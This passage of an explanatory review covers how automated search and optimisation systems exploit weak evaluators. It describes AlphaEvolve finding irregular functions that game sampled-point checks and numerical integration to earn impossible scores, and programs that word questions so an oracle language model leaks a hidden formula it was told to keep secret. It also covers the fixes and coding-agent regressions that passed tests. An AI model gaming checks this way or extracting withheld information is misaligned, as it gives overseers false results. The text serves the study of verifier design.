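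Two of the 13 events in the table may have involved harmless edits, although Wahi describes each event as a corrupted or regressed promotion that didn't happen. In both, the mechanical check rejected the edit because the drafting model had proposed more than one example in a round, but the model's own instructions permitted three. It is also unclear what happened to the gutted rubric. The table counts it as a rejection by the gates, but elsewhere in the report the gate promotes that prompt until a person finds the fault.

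The 13 events in about 50 rounds don't give a failure rate, because the count can't include bad edits that passed every gate. Wahi warns readers not to infer how common each failure is.

The evidence has other limits. One person built the system and wrote the report, all the models came from one commercial family, and the software is private, so outsiders cannot run it. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. On the 100-case suite, one optimisation pass raised the training score by 11.1 percentage points (nine of 81 cases) and the held-out score by 10.5 (two of 19). Wahi regards the close match as the best evidence that the edits helped on new cases. However, re-running an unchanged suite often changes the result by one case, which is half of the held-out gain.

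The same caution applies to Wahi's attempt to improve the judge. After four successive rewrites of its rubric, the judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 23 of 54 directories, down from 25. Wahi then left the rubric unchanged and made the judge give its reasons before its rating, and the matches rose to 28. This change is promising because it needs no new labels and hardly any extra computation. But the result comes from one run, and some of the gain may be closer agreement with the model that produced most of the reference ratings.

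### AlphaEvolve and conditions checked at sample points

The failures at Wahi's company involved language, where a right answer is hard to define exactly. In mathematics the requirement is exact, but a program may still check only part of it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe such failures in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, which reports on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and selecting them.

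A language model makes small changes to the higher-scoring programs found so far. An evaluator, which the user usually writes, runs and scores each new program. In most of these experiments, each program searched for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of spheres, within a fixed time such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the 67 problems researchers tried, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition only at selected points when the condition had to hold everywhere.

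Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them, for example at x = 0.05, it equals −1. Testing every 0.01 would catch this function but not cos(200πx), which equals 1 at all the new points. A search that proposes thousands of functions may find one that is positive at whatever points the evaluator uses but negative elsewhere.

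Testing more points gives a guarantee only if something limits how fast the function can change. If its slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below the nearest tested value. With a slope of at most 10, points 0.1 apart and tested values of at least 1, the function is at least 0.5 everywhere between them. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of about −2.1, which doesn't rule out negative values.

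The clearest documented case came from the first problem the team attempted. It concerns the overlap between a function f and a copy of f shifted by a distance t, measured as the area under their product. The goal is to make the smallest overlap for t between 0 and 1 as large as possible relative to the square of the area under |f|. For example, if f is 1 between 0 and 2 and zero elsewhere, the overlap is 2 − t. Its smallest value is 1, at t = 1, and the area under |f| is 2, so the ratio is 1/4. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

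AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this method and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues don't give the exact trick, but a simple example shows how an irregular function can mislead the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator estimates the area between 0 and 1 by averaging the function's values at ten points. If the function has a spike 10 high and 0.001 wide at each point and is zero elsewhere, its area is 0.1, but the estimate is 10. The ratio rises if such errors inflate the overlap more than they inflate the squared total area.

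The proven limit of 0.411 made the cheating obvious, because any higher score had to be wrong. But this range check, like the one on the spring, would have missed a smaller error, so a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a discovery.

The team proposes to fix this by letting AlphaEvolve submit only bounded step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. For these functions, checking a finite number of points can be enough. As t increases, the overlap follows a straight line between multiples of the step width, so it cannot spike between them. If 1 is such a multiple, the smallest overlap occurs at one of these points, and a program can calculate it exactly apart from rounding.

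The researchers didn't return to this problem, so they haven't shown that the repair works there. They did use step functions on related problems and improved the earlier bounds, in one case lowering an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The best function may not be a step function, but the team can get closer to it by using narrower steps. Its best result on another of these problems used 50,000 steps.

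A verifier can also be exact on every case it tests and still leave out cases that matter. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that works on a square grid of any size. The evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 × 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but its program was unreliable at other sizes, which the score did not cover.

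### An oracle that revealed the answer

Georgiev and colleagues report one case in which they found an exploit and fixed it. In a game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program gained 1,000 points for each correct identification. It lost 1 point each time it requested the function's value at a chosen input, and 10 points each time it asked a simple question of a language model that had access to the function. The game ended after five wrong answers.

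The language model was instructed not to reveal the function. At first, the programs asked reasonable questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wordings that made the model repeat the formula in its reply, which might begin "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs then competed on how quickly they tricked the model into revealing the answer.

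The researchers chose a weak model because each evaluation took hundreds of calls, and they could afford only a very inexpensive model. They tested each program on about a hundred hidden functions so that it couldn't succeed by specialising or by luck, and each function required several questions. With fewer functions, they could have afforded a better model, but the scores would have been noisier and easier to overfit.

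The repair allowed only the answers "yes" and "no", and the software replaced anything else with "yes". A formula can't fit into such an answer, so this closed the leak however a program worded its question. The weak model still often gave the wrong answer, especially for complicated functions. The resulting programs beat programs that could only look up values, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

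Both this repair and the step functions limit what can pass between the agent and the verifier. Guo and colleagues did the same by having a hidden audit return only accept or reject. Such a limit can work against tricks nobody has thought of yet. If the model had instead been given a stricter instruction, the search would probably have found another wording.

### Leaving the expensive check until the end

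In several of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used an approximate check during the search, where the evaluator runs thousands of times and has to be fast. They then used a more reliable check on the results, which need it only once.

| Problem | Check during the search | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials whose size varies little around a circle | Values at points on the circle | The same test with more points |
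| Spheres that all touch a central sphere | Total overlap, in ordinary computer arithmetic | A mathematical argument that turns a near-solution into an exact one |
| Small sets that contain a line in every direction, in three dimensions | Size of the set for many prime numbers | A written proof from an AI system, and in one instance a formal proof |
| Evenly balanced points on a sphere | An error below 0.00000001 | None yet; the team leaves certification to later work |

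The sphere problem has a well-chosen tolerance. Because of rounding, the best arrangement that AlphaEvolve finds may contain tiny overlaps. The total overlap had to be smaller than about 10⁻²⁰ because mathematical results then guarantee that an exact arrangement exists nearby. This tolerance comes from a proof about the problem, unlike KernelBench's 0.01, which applies to every kernel regardless of the size of its outputs. With this method, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number of touching spheres in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

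Proofs can't replace approximate checks everywhere. In three dimensions, an AI system called Deep Think derived a formula for the size of each set of lines, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. A match made them more confident in the proof. For certainty, they had another system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal proof that a proof assistant could check. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the proofs by hand, which is the slowest method.

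A stronger check can also change the result a team can claim. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The researchers estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84, but their rigorous calculation guarantees only that it is at least 1.81. That lower figure still supports the claim of an improvement, because they estimate the two earlier candidates at 1.7391 and 1.7699.

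If a team runs the stronger check only at the end, and the search has spent days exploiting the approximate one, the stronger check will reject the winner and the team will have little to show for the work. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. They call the fast one leaky, though they don't describe an exploit there. Running the slow evaluator on each new best result would be a reasonable compromise in such cases, because new best results are rare and are the most likely to contain an exploit, but it wouldn't recover good candidates that the fast check scored too low.

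### Coding-agent releases that passed their tests

Companies face a similar choice whenever they change a coding agent's harness. They can run ordinary software tests on every change, or they can have the agent attempt real tasks, which costs far more. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when developers rely mainly on software tests. The study tests an assumption also made with self-improving agents, that a harness improves because each change passed the checks, although here developers, not the agent, make the changes and release them as ordinary product updates.

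The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent from Alibaba. They ran every release with the same language model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task, for a total of 3,500 runs. Keeping the model fixed matters because users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update.

The share of tasks solved showed no statistically significant improvement, even though the harness had grown substantially. Some early releases did better than later ones, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Results fluctuated from release to release, and the researchers traced several drops to particular code changes, each of which had passed all the project's existing automated checks.

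Ordinary tests can miss such a regression even when they are correct. Suppose a developer changes the harness to remove old file contents from long conversations. A test can confirm that the contents are gone and the program still runs, but it can't show that the model now opens the same file five times because it no longer has the contents. That effect appears only when the model works on a task in the harness.

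The study found no significant improvement, but this doesn't show that the agent declined overall. With 50 tasks, it could also have missed a small gain. Using a single fixed model may have put the newer releases at a disadvantage, because developers may have adapted them to newer models. The tasks measure only bug fixing, while some of the added code may have served other purposes, such as security or support for extensions. These limitations explain the rise in token use less easily, although some users might accept it in return for those features.

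The time it takes to test agents on real tasks helps explain why projects leave it out. Each of the study's 100 runs per release could last up to ten minutes, so a full test could take up to about 17 hours if the runs go one after another. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, counting preliminary versions, so testing every release would take 1,000 runs a week. OpenCode, another coding agent, averaged 18 releases a week. By comparison, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the code editor VS Code had fewer than one.

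Even 100 runs would catch only large regressions. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks and an update lowers this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, a team would need about 1,500 independent runs of each version. Running both versions on the same tasks lowers the number, but measuring every release this precisely is still impractical for a project that releases every day. A self-improving agent that proposes a change every few minutes has even less time to test each one.

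Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the harness into ten components and compared changes in each with the results. Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the part that communicates with the language model and the part that selects the model's input. Changes to security and extensions were usually harmless. A team could save runs by testing on real tasks only when an update changes either of the first two parts, and relying on ordinary tests for the rest.

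That policy would rest on correlations from one product, and a single release often changes several components at once. The researchers also compared 22 other characteristics of the releases with their results. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.438), but some correlations will appear by chance among so many comparisons. A team that adopted the policy could check it by also running real tasks on a random sample of the supposedly safe updates.
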